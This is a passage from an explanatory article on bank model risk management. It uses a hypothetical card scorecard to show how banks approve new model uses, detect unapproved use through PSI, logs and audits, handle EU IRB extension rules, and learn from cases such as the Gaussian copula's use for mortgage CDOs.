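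In Deloitte's survey, 24% of banks managed model risk in Excel, down from 28% in 2023, and another 10% had no tool at all. A spreadsheet can hold the sample entry, but unless someone adds controls, anyone with access can overwrite a restriction, and nobody gets a reminder when an approval expires.

The PRA's evidence is narrower but more convincing, because its staff compared banks' inventories with the banks' own policies. In some cases the two didn't match. For example, a policy might rate every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity, while the inventory listed such models as low. The PRA also reported that missing or inaccurate inventory information left firms with an incomplete view of their total model risk. The PRA (2025) presented these findings to 21 firms that October without saying how many had the problem. At a separate meeting the same month, heads of model risk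 from ten banks and building societies said early experiments with AI had exposed similar weaknesses in how their firms managed inventories, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025).

Deloitte's completeness figures count models rather than uses, so the invented bank could score 100% without recording that the limits team uses CC-014 every day. The 2011 guidance called for internal auditors to assess both the accuracy and the completeness of the inventory, a task the 2026 text no longer mentions. An auditor who checks selected entries will find errors in what the bank has recorded. To find an unrecorded use like the limits team's, the auditor has to start from a decision, such as how the bank set a particular customer's limit, and trace the number back to the model that produced it.

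## Judging and approving a new use

When someone asks to use a model for something new, reviewers can check the inventory to see what the bank has already tested it for. They then have to decide how much of the evidence from those tests applies to the new use.

Specialists in educational testing have argued about this for decades. The psychologist Samuel Messick wrote in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusions and actions people base on a test score, so a test can't be valid in general. For example, an arithmetic test might show what pupils learned last year but be a poor way to choose trainee accountants. Michael Kane later turned the idea into a method in which evaluators write down every assumption that leads from the raw answers to the decision, then look for evidence on the doubtful ones. For the credit card scorecard, the assumptions include that the application form is accurate,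 that the points rank applicants by risk, that the odds chart gives the right default rate at each score, and that the bank makes money by accepting everyone above the cut-off. In a new use, the early assumptions can still hold while a later one fails.

Some psychologists reject this view, including Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test is valid if it measures something real, regardless of how people use the score. For a bank, the disagreement is mostly a matter of terminology, because even a scorecard that measured default risk perfectly would need separate evidence that a particular decision based on it was sound.

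### Why the old evidence may not carry over

**A different population.** Suppose the bank wants to offer its card to small businesses, using the scorecard to score each owner. In one score band, 2% of approved card applicants default. The bank earns a 3% margin after funding and running costs, and loses 60% of the balance when a customer defaults. Its profit is 3% − (2% × 60%) = 1.8% of the amount lent. If 6% of small businesses in that band default, its profit is 3% − (6% × 60%) = −0.6%. On $50 million of lending, an expected profit of $900,000 becomes a loss of $300,000.

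The scorecard may still rank the businesses as well as it ranks consumers. The table adds a band on either side, on the assumption that small businesses default three times as often as consumers in each band.

| Score band | Consumers who default | Profit on consumers | Businesses that default | Profit on businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1% | 2.4% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Middle | 2% | 1.8% | 6% | −0.6% |
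| Low | 4% | 0.6% | 12% | −4.2% |

A common measure of ranking power is the chance that a randomly chosen good account scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. If a third of each group falls in each band, this chance is about 65% for both groups. A validator who checked only this measure would approve the new use. The bank breaks even at a default rate of 3% ÷ 60% = 5%, so it can lend profitably to businesses in the high band. The bank needs a new odds chart and a higher cut-off, but may not need a new scorecard.

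Comparing the two groups' application forms wouldn't have revealed the problem. The owners might match the bank's card customers in income, existing debt and time at their address, and still default more often because their businesses fail.

A new use may require a different quantity from the one the model estimates. The scorecard estimates the chance of default within twelve months. To use it for five-year car loans, the bank has to convert a one-year estimate, say 2%, into a five-year figure. Assuming 2% every year gives 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. But if defaults peak in the second and third years, with yearly rates of 2%, 4%, 4%, 3% and 2%, the total is about 14.1%. The ranking of applicants may also change, because people who miss payments in the first year aren't necessarily like those who start missing them in the third.

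**Different costs of error.** Suppose the bank uses the score to decide which customers to phone before a payment is due. A call costs $4 and prevents one in ten defaults, and each default costs $2,000. A call is worth making if the chance of default × 10% × $2,000 is more than $4, so the chance of default must be above 2%.

This changes which errors matter. If the scorecard predicts a 3% default risk for customers whose true risk is 1%, card approvals aren't affected, because both figures are below the 5% break-even rate. But the bank will now phone all of these customers. If there are 100,000 of them, it will spend $400,000 to prevent 100 defaults that would have cost it $200,000 in total. Validators who tested the scorecard for approvals probably focused on applicants near the cut-off and had little reason to worry about this error.

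**People may adapt to the model.** The bank built the scorecard from applications by people who mostly didn't know how it worked. If the bank sells the business card through brokers and pays them for each approval, the brokers will soon learn which answers score well and coach applicants to give them. A back-test on old applications can't detect this because nobody coached those applicants. The economists Rajan, Seru and Vig found that lenders adapted too in the US mortgage market.

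Bank staff may have similar incentives. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), on how supervisors should assess banks' capital models, notes that people responsible for making loans tend to assign better ratings to increase sales. Supervisors therefore have to check that someone independent approves any manual change to a rating. Reviewers of a new use can likewise ask who gains from a higher score and which inputs that person controls. The bank can then verify those inputs or stop giving points for them.

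### Reusing a capital model for loan-loss provisions

Banks often reuse the models that help set their capital to calculate loan-loss provisions. Capital absorbs unexpected losses, while provisions are deductions in a bank's accounts for losses it expects. Both calculations need estimates of how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would lose, so reuse saves work and keeps the bank's figures comparable. But the two calculations need different versions of those estimates.

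Under the European Commission's rules, supervisors check that the default estimates in capital models are based on the long-run average of yearly default rates. This stops capital requirements from swinging too much with the economy. Provisions under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans, must reflect current conditions and forecasts.

If a bank has a $1 billion portfolio and loses 40% of the balance when a borrower defaults, a long-run default rate of 2% gives an expected annual loss of $1 billion × 2% × 40% = $8 million. In a downturn, when the bank expects 5% to default, the expected loss is $20 million. Even if the capital model is working correctly, a bank that copied its $8 million figure into the accounts would be $12 million short in the downturn. In a good year with 1% defaults, it would have twice the $4 million it needed.

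Banks that adapt a capital model usually keep its ranking of borrowers and change the rest. They link default rates to economic variables such as unemployment, then average several forecasts, weighted by probability. For example, a bank might forecast a 30% chance of a downturn in which 5% of borrowers default, a 50% chance of an average year in which 2% do, and a 20% chance of a good year in which 1% do. The expected default rate would then be 2.7%, and the provision $10.8 million.

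They also remove deliberate caution. Capital rules require extra margins where data are thin, and loss estimates that allow for downturns. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, so keeping those margins in the accounts can be an error. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that any adjustment for model uncertainty in published accounts must comply with accounting rules.

Finally, the bank may need a longer horizon. If a loan has become significantly riskier since the bank made it, IFRS 9 requires a provision for losses over the rest of the loan's life. If default rates are 5%, 4% and 3% in the three remaining years, about 11.5% of borrowers default. If this applied to every loan in the portfolio, the provision would be about $46 million, ignoring repayments and discounting.

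Each of these adaptations needs its own validation. The link to unemployment is probably the hardest to test, because a bank's default data may cover only one or two recessions. The earlier approval of the capital model provides no evidence about that link.

### From request to expiry

A bank can turn all this into a procedure. First, the team that wants the new use submits a request, in which it states whom the model will score, for which product and decision, and how much the team expects to lend. Reviewers then do a gap analysis, comparing the request with the approved use line by line. The analysis for the small business card might look like this.

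| Term | Approved use | Requested use | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Consumers in the home region | Small business owners in the same region | Measure default rates by score |
| Product | Standard card, up to $10,000 | Business card, up to $10,000 | Check whether businesses draw more of their credit lines |
| Quantity | 90 days behind within 12 months | Same | None |
| Decision | Accept or decline | Same | Recalculate the cut-off |
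| Costs of error | 3% margin, 60% loss on default | Assumed to be the same | Check the 60% against other business lending |
| Influence on inputs | Applicants | Applicants and paid brokers | Verify the answers brokers can coach |

Extra testing focuses on the gaps. The bank might first run the scorecard on business owners who are already customers, or buy past records from a credit bureau. It could also compare the results with a vendor's small business score. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended such comparisons but warned that a close match can be falsely reassuring. Two models built on consumer data might give similar scores and both be wrong about businesses.

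If there is no usable history, the bank can run a small pilot. Suppose it issues 300 business cards in the middle score band. If the odds chart is right, about 6 customers will default within a year, but if the true rate is 6%, about 18 will. A correct chart would hardly ever produce 18 defaults by chance, so the pilot should expose the problem. With only 50 cards, there is about a 40% chance of seeing two defaults or fewer even at the true rate of 6%, and the bank could easily conclude that the chart is right.

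It would take about 3,000 accounts, however, to reliably distinguish a 6% default rate from the 5% at which the bank breaks even. With a pilot of 300, the bank might therefore learn quickly that its default estimate is wrong but wait much longer to learn whether the business card makes money. The pilot is cheap, with an expected loss of $18,000 if all 300 customers borrow the full $10,000.

Someone outside the sales team then decides whether to approve the new use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks that find significant deficiencies in a model should forbid its use, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until they have fixed them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, they should reject the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested judging validators' influence by cases in which their work had changed a model or its use. A bank could apply this to new uses by counting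 how many requests its reviewers refuse or narrow. If they approve all 60 requests in a year unchanged, the review is probably a formality, unless the teams making the requests are unusually good at screening their own ideas.

An approval needs conditions based on the test results. For the business card, the bank might accept only owners in the high score band, use a separate odds chart, and verify any answer a broker supplied. It should record the business card as a new approved use in the inventory, with its own limits and validation date.

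The approval should also expire. A sensible expiry date is soon after the bank has tracked its first business customers for a full year, when it can compare the defaults it forecast with those that occurred.

### Using a model before validation is complete

The bank often can't finish validation before it starts using a model, because it has to lend to small businesses to find out how they repay. The US guidance allows the bank to start early with controls such as limits on use, but the Federal Reserve's 2026 text doesn't explain how tight those limits should be.

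One way to set a lending limit is to work backwards from the loss the bank can accept. Suppose it is willing to lose $250,000 and thinks that at worst 12% of the businesses will default. It would then lose 4.2% of what it lends, so it should lend no more than about $6 million. The calculation has to use the pessimistic default rate, since the bank is limiting its lending because it doesn't trust its central estimate.

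A time limit alone gives much less protection. If the business card team lends $6 million a month, it will have lent $72 million by the time its first customers complete a year. At a 12% default rate, the bank would lose about $3 million. A six-month permission also expires before any twelve-month outcome is available, so when the team asks for a renewal, the reviewer will have little more evidence than before. It is safer to stop new lending when the total reaches the cap and wait for those outcomes.

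While it waits, the bank can look for early signs such as missed first payments. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended such measures for models with long horizons, in addition to the later back-test. They also wanted temporary exceptions to come with limits on use and a timetable for completing validation.

Another common safeguard is to make the estimates more cautious, but this can fail if nobody knows how wrong they are. If the bank doubles the scorecard's 2% estimate to 4% to be safe, the estimate is still below the 5% break-even rate, so the bank keeps approving businesses that lose it money. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore asked banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed. Here the bank lacks the data to do that, so a cap on lending works better because it doesn't require that data.

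### When a European supervisor has to agree

In the United States, a bank judges an extension for itself, under guidance that since April 2026 has asked it only to consider further analysis. Under European Union law, a bank can't make some of these decisions alone. The internal ratings based (IRB) approach lets an EU bank, with permission, use its own default and loss estimates to calculate its risk-weighted assets (its loans scaled by their riskiness), which determine how much capital it needs. The permission covers each rating system (a model with its data, processes and controls) for a defined range of loans. *Article 143 Permission to use the IRB Approach* (2020), part of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, requires prior permission for any material change to that range.

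*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets out what counts as material. A bank needs approval to extend a rating system to the same type of product or borrower in another business unit. It also needs approval for a new type of product or borrower, unless it shows that the model's data represent the new loans and that the new borrowers and lending standards are comparable to the existing ones. The bank can make other extensions after giving its supervisor two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object.

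The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed a simpler test in March 2026. Under its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), every extension would need approval unless the bank proves that the data behind its ranking and the data behind its default and loss estimates are both representative of the added loans. The status page for the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* lists the draft as submitted to the European Commission and not yet applicable, so the 2014 criteria still apply.

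The draft also requires approval, even if the data are representative, when the added loans' risk-weighted assets are at least 15% of those the rating system already covers. If a system covers €2 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank could add €250 million (12.5%) by giving notice, but would need approval to add €350 million (17.5%). It can't avoid the limit by splitting one extension into parts. The EBA reasons that the harm from a poor fit grows with the size of the extension relative to the existing range. That makes sense for a single model, but a bank could add €2.9 billion to a €20 billion mortgage system without approval, while a small system would reach the limit with a few million.

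For an extension, the bank must submit the reason for the extension, proof of internal approval, an independently reviewed explanation of why the extension belongs in its category, and evidence of how the model performs. If the extension needs approval, the bank must also send its validation reports. A US bank that documented the same points for its own reviewers would have a good extension file, but no outsider would have to read it before the bank began lending.

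Prior permission has proved slow. According to the EBA, the number of applications strained supervisors and delayed banks' model changes, including repairs to known faults. It also left supervisors less time for models that worried them. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. More than 90% followed requests from banks, so the ECB started at most seven for other reasons. The EBA considered relying on numerical thresholds alone, but estimated that this would cut the number of changes needing approval by about 70%, which it judged excessive.

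The ECB announced that from 1 October 2026 banks could implement most material changes and extensions soon after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control staff must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules. For extensions, the ECB doesn't let risk weights fall below their current level until it has investigated on site. Suppose a bank extends a model to €100 million of small business loans that now have a risk weight of 75%, and the model gives 50%. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank must still hold €6 million rather than €4 million until the investigation. A low estimate doesn't reduce the bank's capital requirement during that time, which removes one motive for a careless extension.

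But the floor doesn't correct the lending decisions themselves, so a bank that used the same estimate to approve and price loans could lend at a loss while holding the right amount of capital. EU permission is also narrower than a bank's own extension review. It covers the range of loans a capital model rates, and moving a score from approving cards to setting credit limits wouldn't by itself extend that range. Under the draft, new lending of a type the model already rates isn't an extension either, so a gradual change in who applies for an ordinary card might not require permission.

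### The EU use test

EU banks also have a reason to use their capital models more widely. To get permission to calculate capital with these models, a bank has to pass the use test, which requires the ratings and estimates behind the calculation to play an essential role in how it runs its business. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, supervisors check that these ratings and estimates matter in approving, renewing and restructuring loans, setting lending policy, monitoring borrowers and allocating capital internally. If the bank also uses them for pricing, debt collection or provisions, supervisors assess how far that contributes to passing the test.

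A bank must normally have used a broadly compliant rating system internally for at least three years before using it to calculate capital requirements. The Commission's reason is that staff and managers should be used to the estimates and understand their weaknesses. Internal use also gives the bank a reason to make its estimates accurate. An estimate of default risk that is too low lets the bank hold less capital, but it also leads to bad loans if the bank uses it in lending decisions.

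The use test is in tension with the invented bank's narrow approval for its card scorecard. That entry sensibly rules out setting credit limits, pricing and collections, because the model was tested only for approvals. To use the scorecard's default estimates for capital, the bank would have to give them a larger role. An official reason to use a model more widely doesn't make the new uses valid, so each one should still go through the bank's extension procedure.

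Wide use also makes a single error more expensive. If the bank estimates that 2% of its small business customers will default and the true figure is 6%, it approves too many loans, charges too little for them and holds too little capital. On $50 million of lending with a 60% loss on default, its provisions would be $0.6 million instead of $1.8 million. Comparing the bank's prices, capital and provisions with each other wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all be based on the same estimate.

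Supervisors check that a bank's capital and internal figures are consistent, but accept differences that are reasonable and fully documented. A single rating system could therefore support both the $8 million long-run figure and the $20 million provision, if the bank can explain the $12 million difference. Under the 2014 regulation, a bank must notify its supervisor before it starts using different estimates internally, although the EBA's draft drops this from the list of changes needing prior notice.

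## Detecting and stopping unapproved use

A bank has to look for unapproved uses of its models because people may not request a review before they start. For example, a branch may begin scoring students, or a team may find a score in a database and use it, without filing a request. The bank can't rely on accuracy statistics alone to find these uses. *Model Usage*, a section of the Central Bank of the UAE's rulebook, tells banks to manage use separately because appropriate use is "independent from the quality of such model".

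### Watching the inputs

Banks commonly check whether current applicants still resemble the people in the development sample. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, note that it is widely used although its origins and properties are poorly documented. The formula is

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

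where the sum runs over the score bands, the expected shares come from the development sample and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its two shares match. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, whether the share rose or fell.

Suppose the development sample for the credit card scorecard had 50% of applicants in the high band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the low band. This month the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

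| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.241 |

Whether a value of 0.24 triggers an alarm depends on the threshold used. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) gives the usual rules of thumb, under which a value below 0.10 means little shift and one above 0.25 requires action. Minitab's software documentation, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as a severe difference. The same month's applicants would therefore count as severely different at a bank using Minitab's threshold but fall just short of requiring action at a bank using the rules of thumb.

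Yurdakul objects that people use these cut-offs without knowing how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. Both error rates depend heavily on sample size. If two samples come from the same population, the index averages roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bands, a reference group of 10,000 and 100 new applicants, the average is about 0.09, and the index will pass 0.10 by chance about a third of the time. With 4,000 new applicants, the average is about 0.003, so an index of 0.05 would reflect a real change in who applies, but neither convention would flag it.

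The index also covers all applicants together, so it can miss a change in a small group. Suppose a branch ignores the restriction on students, who now make up 200 of the 4,000 monthly applicants. If 20% of the students score in the high band, 30% in the middle and 50% in the low band, the overall shares move only to 48.5%, 30% and 21.5%, and the index is about 0.0015. A software rule that rejects any application marked "full-time student" would catch the first student application.

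Suppose the collections team, which chases overdue payments, starts using customers' stored application scores to decide whom to phone, even though the inventory entry forbids it. The approvals team is still scoring the same kinds of applicants, so shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would stay the same. Every logarithm is then ln(1) = 0, so the index stays at zero for as long as the misuse lasts.

The formula would work on the collections team's customers. Overdue customers tend to have lower scores, and if their shares were 20%, 30% and 50%, the index would be 0.55, far above the usual alarm levels. But nobody will run the calculation on those customers without first knowing that the team uses the score.

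### Outcomes and overrides

Back-testing can reveal an unapproved population if the new customers default more often than the scorecard predicts. It takes at least a year here, and the bank may miss the problem unless it tests those customers separately. Suppose 500 of 10,000 new accounts belong to students, a group the scorecard wasn't approved for. The scorecard forecasts a 2% default rate for everyone, but the students default at 6%. The bank expects 200 defaults and gets 220, which passes the back-test because chance alone would produce between about 173 and 227 defaults 95% of the time. A back-test of the students alone would clearly fail, with 30 defaults against an expected 10.

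Some models have no complete record of outcomes to compare with their output. The OCC gave the example of models that detect money laundering, where nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place. Its 2021 handbook, now withdrawn, described checking both the model's alerts and a sample of the activity it didn't flag. A back-test of card approvals has a similar gap for the collections team, because it compares the score with later defaults and contains no information about phone calls.

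Overrides are cases in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track how those cases turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision. Breaking overrides down by branch, product and type of applicant can also reveal scope creep. If loan officers reverse 3% of decisions overall but 25% of those on students, they have probably noticed that the model doesn't suit students, and the bank has learned that the model is being used on them.

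A low override rate is harder to interpret. Loan officers may agree with the scorecard, or they may have stopped thinking about it. A program that automatically acts on the score produces no overrides. The collections team has no reason to record one either, since it chose to use the score.

### Asking people and checking the logs

A bank can look for unapproved use by asking the people who own and use its models. In a periodic attestation, a model's owner signs a statement of who uses the model and for what. The bank can also have users declare each use themselves. O'Reilly's *Model Usage and Change Management*, a manual for risk software, describes a form on which users explain how they want to use a model and why. The model's owner approves the use, and the model risk group then reviews the paperwork.

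Attestations are easy to collect and can reveal uses that leave no trace in a computer system, such as a manager consulting a printed list of scores. But the head of card lending can sign one in good faith without knowing what the collections team does with the scores. People can easily agree to "Confirm that the model is used as approved" without checking, so the bank may learn more by asking them to "list every decision in which your team used a customer score last quarter." It can also send that request to departments that aren't on the user list.

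A bank can check the answers against access logs. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Usage Definition and Control* has unusually specific requirements for this. For each model, a bank must record the expected users, how often they will run it, where the inputs come from, and which systems and processes receive the outputs. It must then track actual use against these expectations. A month's log for the card scorecard might look like this.

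| Who requested scores | Requests in October | Listed in the inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card approvals system | 4,000 | Yes, as user |
| Model validation group | 150 | Yes, as validator |
| Collections team | 1,000 | No |
| Reporting database | 31 | No |

The 31 requests from the reporting database may matter more than the 1,000 from collections, because each is a nightly copy of every customer's score. Anyone with access to that database can then read the scores without appearing in the scorecard's own log. To trace this use, the bank has to search for every report, program and spreadsheet that draws on the copied column. It can still lose track of the scores when someone exports a file and emails it.

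A log also records only that someone read a score, not why. A clerk might open a score to answer a customer's complaint, which isn't a lending or collections decision. Someone has to check what each unlisted reader was doing, and will probably stop checking if hundreds of cases a month turn out to be innocent.

Sharing less of a model's output is often an easier way to prevent unapproved use. If the scorecard sends other departments only "accept" or "decline", the collections team has no score to reuse. The software can also refuse requests from teams that aren't on the approved list, much as companies filter requests to language models. Both measures have drawbacks, since loan officers lose a default estimate that helps them with borderline cases and newly approved users have to wait for access.

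### What internal auditors add

Internal auditors check whether the other controls work. Under the 2011 guidance, they were to verify records of model use and evaluate how the bank set and monitored limits on that use, without repeating the validators' work. Anyone who had done some of the validation was to stay out of the audit of the overall system. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text still describes a broad role for internal audit, judging whether model risk practices are rigorous and effective, but only "where internal audit is part of" those practices.

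Auditors who trace individual decisions back to the models behind them can find uses that don't appear in any log, but a small random sample can easily miss them. Suppose 2% of a bank's decisions rely on an unapproved score. If the auditors pick 25 decisions at random, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of finding at least one that does. They would need to check about 150 decisions to raise that chance to 95%.

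Unapproved use tends to cluster in particular kinds of decision. If the collections team uses a score for every call list without approval, auditors can discover this from a single list. Auditors who check one example of each kind of decision, such as approvals, limits, pricing and collections, will therefore find routine misuse much faster than those who check the same number of decisions at random. Even they are likely to miss occasional misuse, and they may visit a department only every few years.

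### Who can stop a use

Suppose the bank has found out about the collections team's unapproved use. The UAE central bank requires banks to document any deviation from expected use and to correct it promptly "by reverting to the intended usage of the model". If the new use turns out to be a good idea, the team can still file a request afterwards, but it gains nothing by having started early.

To revert, someone has to cut off access to the scores, including the copies, and the team needs another way to choose whom to phone, such as starting with the oldest debts. The bank also has to decide what to do about past decisions. After six months at 1,000 customers a month, there could be 6,000 of these, though most may need no correction.

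The 2011 guidance divided responsibility among three groups. Model owners, usually in the business, answered for the model's use and performance. Control staff measured the risk, set limits and oversaw validation. Auditors checked that both groups followed the bank's policies. This leaves a gap in the collections case, because the head of card lending answers for the scorecard's use but can't give orders to the collections team. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 closes that gap by also holding users accountable and having banks document who those users are.

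Control staff need the power to restrict a use even when its users object. A bank that can no longer rely on the 2011 sentence can write that power into its own policy. It should also make sure that the technology department will switch off access on the control staff's instruction alone. If the collections manager also has to sign, the manager can block the restriction.

Some disagreements between a model's developers and its validators have to be escalated. The OCC's handbook suggested that a bank where the same person oversees both groups could send their disputes to a management committee for a vote, from which that person would normally abstain.

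### Effective challenge

Formal authority doesn't help if nobody uses it well. According to the Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter, effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". If any of these is missing, the collections team can probably continue its unapproved use.

Incentives are the hardest part to get right, because the people who know most about a use often benefit from it. The 2011 guidance gives several reasons to be careful with users' opinions of a model. Users may not challenge a model that hardly affects their results or would be expensive to change. They tend to focus on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. They are also less likely to question a result that favours them, and may conclude that the model is safe because its results look good.

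For example, suppose 1,000 customers are overdue each month and the collections team has time to phone 500. Half of the customers have high scores and half have low ones.

| Customers | Pay if phoned | Pay if not phoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 with high scores | 70% | 68% |
| 500 with low scores | 40% | 30% |

The team phones the high scorers because they seem most likely to pay, and it reports that 70% of the people it phoned paid. In total, 500 customers pay: 350 high scorers who were phoned and 150 low scorers who weren't. If the team had phoned the low scorers instead, its success rate would have been only 40%, but 540 customers would have paid: 200 low scorers and 340 high scorers. Because of the misuse, 40 fewer customers pay each month, but the team looks much better, so the practice can go on for years without anyone on the team being dishonest.

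A validator who knows only statistics might confirm that high scorers pay more often and approve the use. One who also understands collections would ask how many of them would have paid without a call. The 2011 guidance therefore called for validators to know the business that used the model as well as the mathematics.

The validator needs influence for an objection to change anything. Under the 2011 guidance, influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. The collections manager can show the board a 70% success rate, so the validator, whose argument is about calls that weren't made, will probably lose unless a senior manager is willing to hear that argument out.

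The 2026 guidance replaces incentives with independence as one of the three ingredients of effective challenge, though it still warns about misaligned incentives between teams. A validator can be independent of the collections team and still have no reason to challenge it, especially if the bank no longer follows the 2011 advice on validators' pay.

### Exceptions that end

The bank may have good reasons not to stop an unapproved use immediately. For example, the collections team may have rebuilt its schedule around the score and need two months to change back. The control staff could then grant a temporary exception.

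An exception is more useful if it also produces evidence. The bank could let the team keep using the score for 90 days, on condition that it phones a random half of the customers in each score group. By then there would be about 750 phoned and 750 unphoned customers with high scores, and the same numbers with low scores. If the percentages in the table are right, the ten-point effect of phoning low scorers would be clear, but the two-point effect on high scorers would be too small to distinguish from chance. The team would then have good grounds to change whom it phones, and the validators could judge a proper request.

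An exception also needs a condition that ends it early. In a consultation draft, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) proposed that firms set a maximum tolerance for models that perform worse than expected. If a model breached predefined thresholds, the firm would recalibrate or rebuild it and apply controls such as closer monitoring or an alternative model.

The team's access should end automatically on the end date, say day 90, so that someone has to make a case for extending it. If the bank only sends a reminder, the use may continue because a busy control department hasn't got round to making the case for stopping it. The pressure to be lenient is greatest when a model gives welcome answers, as at JPMorgan, which rushed through a new risk model before its 2012 trading loss.

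### Controls that exist only on paper

A bank can have all of these controls in its policies and still rarely stop anyone. One sign is an exception that the bank keeps renewing. A single renewal may be reasonable, for example if the outcome data arrived late, but a 90-day exception renewed four times lasts about 15 months and is by then an approval that nobody reviewed. The OCC's handbook listed temporary exemptions, overdue validations and models in use without validation among the things board reports may cover. But a report that shows 12 open exceptions every quarter could mean 12 new ones each time or the same 12 for years, so the board needs to see how old each exception is and how often the bank has renewed it.

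Controls may not be working if reviewers approve every request or if control staff have never shut down an existing use. If the bank thinks teams are dropping weak ideas before a formal refusal, it can check by recording withdrawn requests. It shouldn't set a target for refusals, since validators could meet one by turning down requests that don't matter.

Validators who report to the business are a third warning sign. If the head of card lending sets a validator's bonus, the validator will find it hard to oppose a profitable use of the card scorecard. SS1/23 requires validators to have separate reporting lines from developers and owners. Both US texts are less strict about structure, which is reasonable because a separate department can be just as timid. The OCC also noticed that developers and validators tend to have very similar skills and may consult each other informally, which can weaken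 their independence under any reporting structure. Still, a bank can change a reporting line more easily than it can prove that a validator felt free to object.

A bank can test its controls with a drill. An auditor could have a team that isn't on the user list request a few hundred card scores, without telling the control staff, and measure how long it takes for someone to ask why. If nobody has asked after three months, the bank has learned that nobody reads its access log.

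## Cases of models used past their limits

Banks with limits, validators and risk committees have still lost billions of dollars after relying on models. The role of scope creep varied widely across the five cases below. It was a main cause of the losses on mortgage-based securities before 2008 but only a minor cause of the losses at the three banks. In the last case, the new uses were outside banking.

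| Case | What the model was for | What people used it for | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian copula, before 2008 | Losses on pools of corporate loans | Rating securities built from mortgages | Scope creep and thin data |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Trading losses on a bad day | The same, while the portfolio tripled | Faulty model, ignored warnings |
| Credit Suisse, 2021 | Possible loss if a client defaulted | The same | Ignored warnings |
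| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Effect of interest rates on the bank's value | The same, with a changed assumption | Ignored warnings, altered model |
| Consumer credit files | Risk of default on a loan | Insurance prices and hiring | New uses beyond lenders' control |

### Corporate loan models and mortgages

A Gaussian copula combines the default risks of many borrowers into a probability of loss on the whole pool. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace its use in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who modelled pools of corporate loans in the late 1980s. Its most important use became valuing collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income from a pool of debt into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults.

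In Vasicek's simplest version, with a very large number of similar loans, the chance that no more than a share x of them default is

N[(√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) ÷ √ρ],

where p is each loan's chance of default, ρ is the correlation between the values of any two borrowers' assets, N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of default over five years, which is typical of a company with a low investment-grade rating, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance of that is about 0.16%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 2.1%, so the supposedly safe tranche is about as likely to lose money as a single loan is to default. The average default rate is 2% in both cases, so a validator who checked only the average would miss the difference.

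Credit rating agencies applied this method to a new kind of CDO, whose pool consisted of mortgage-backed securities. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry when it introduced its CDO software in November 2001. It used the same figure for securities backed by the same type of mortgage, as MacKenzie and Spears report in a companion paper, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014). The agencies had little data on how such securities defaulted together, so they relied largely on judgement.

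They also underestimated how often the securities would default. Their records of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) began in the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. This error can matter more than an error in the correlation. In the example above, if the correlation stays at 0.3 but each security's chance of default rises from 2% to 10%, the top tranche's risk rises from 0.16% to about 6%.

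When house prices fell, large numbers of these securities defaulted together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage-based CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

Scope creep probably explains much of this failure, because the agencies made only modest changes to a method for corporate debt without working out how the new product differed. But even a model designed for mortgages would have gone wrong with default rates from such a benign period. It also didn't help that one group at the agencies rated the mortgage securities and another took those ratings as its starting point for the CDO.

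A review of the new use at the agencies should have caught the problem. The buyers' own analysis should have caught it too, but many buyers did very little analysis. In February 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare because it had no model of its own.

Not everyone trusted the formula. Before the crisis, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modellers at investment banks and hedge funds, and five gave an opinion of it. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One called it "fundamentally flawed". A junior modeller at a hedge fund came closest to defending it, but admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. The interviews are few, but they are valuable because they took place before the crisis, so nobody was trying to avoid blame for it.

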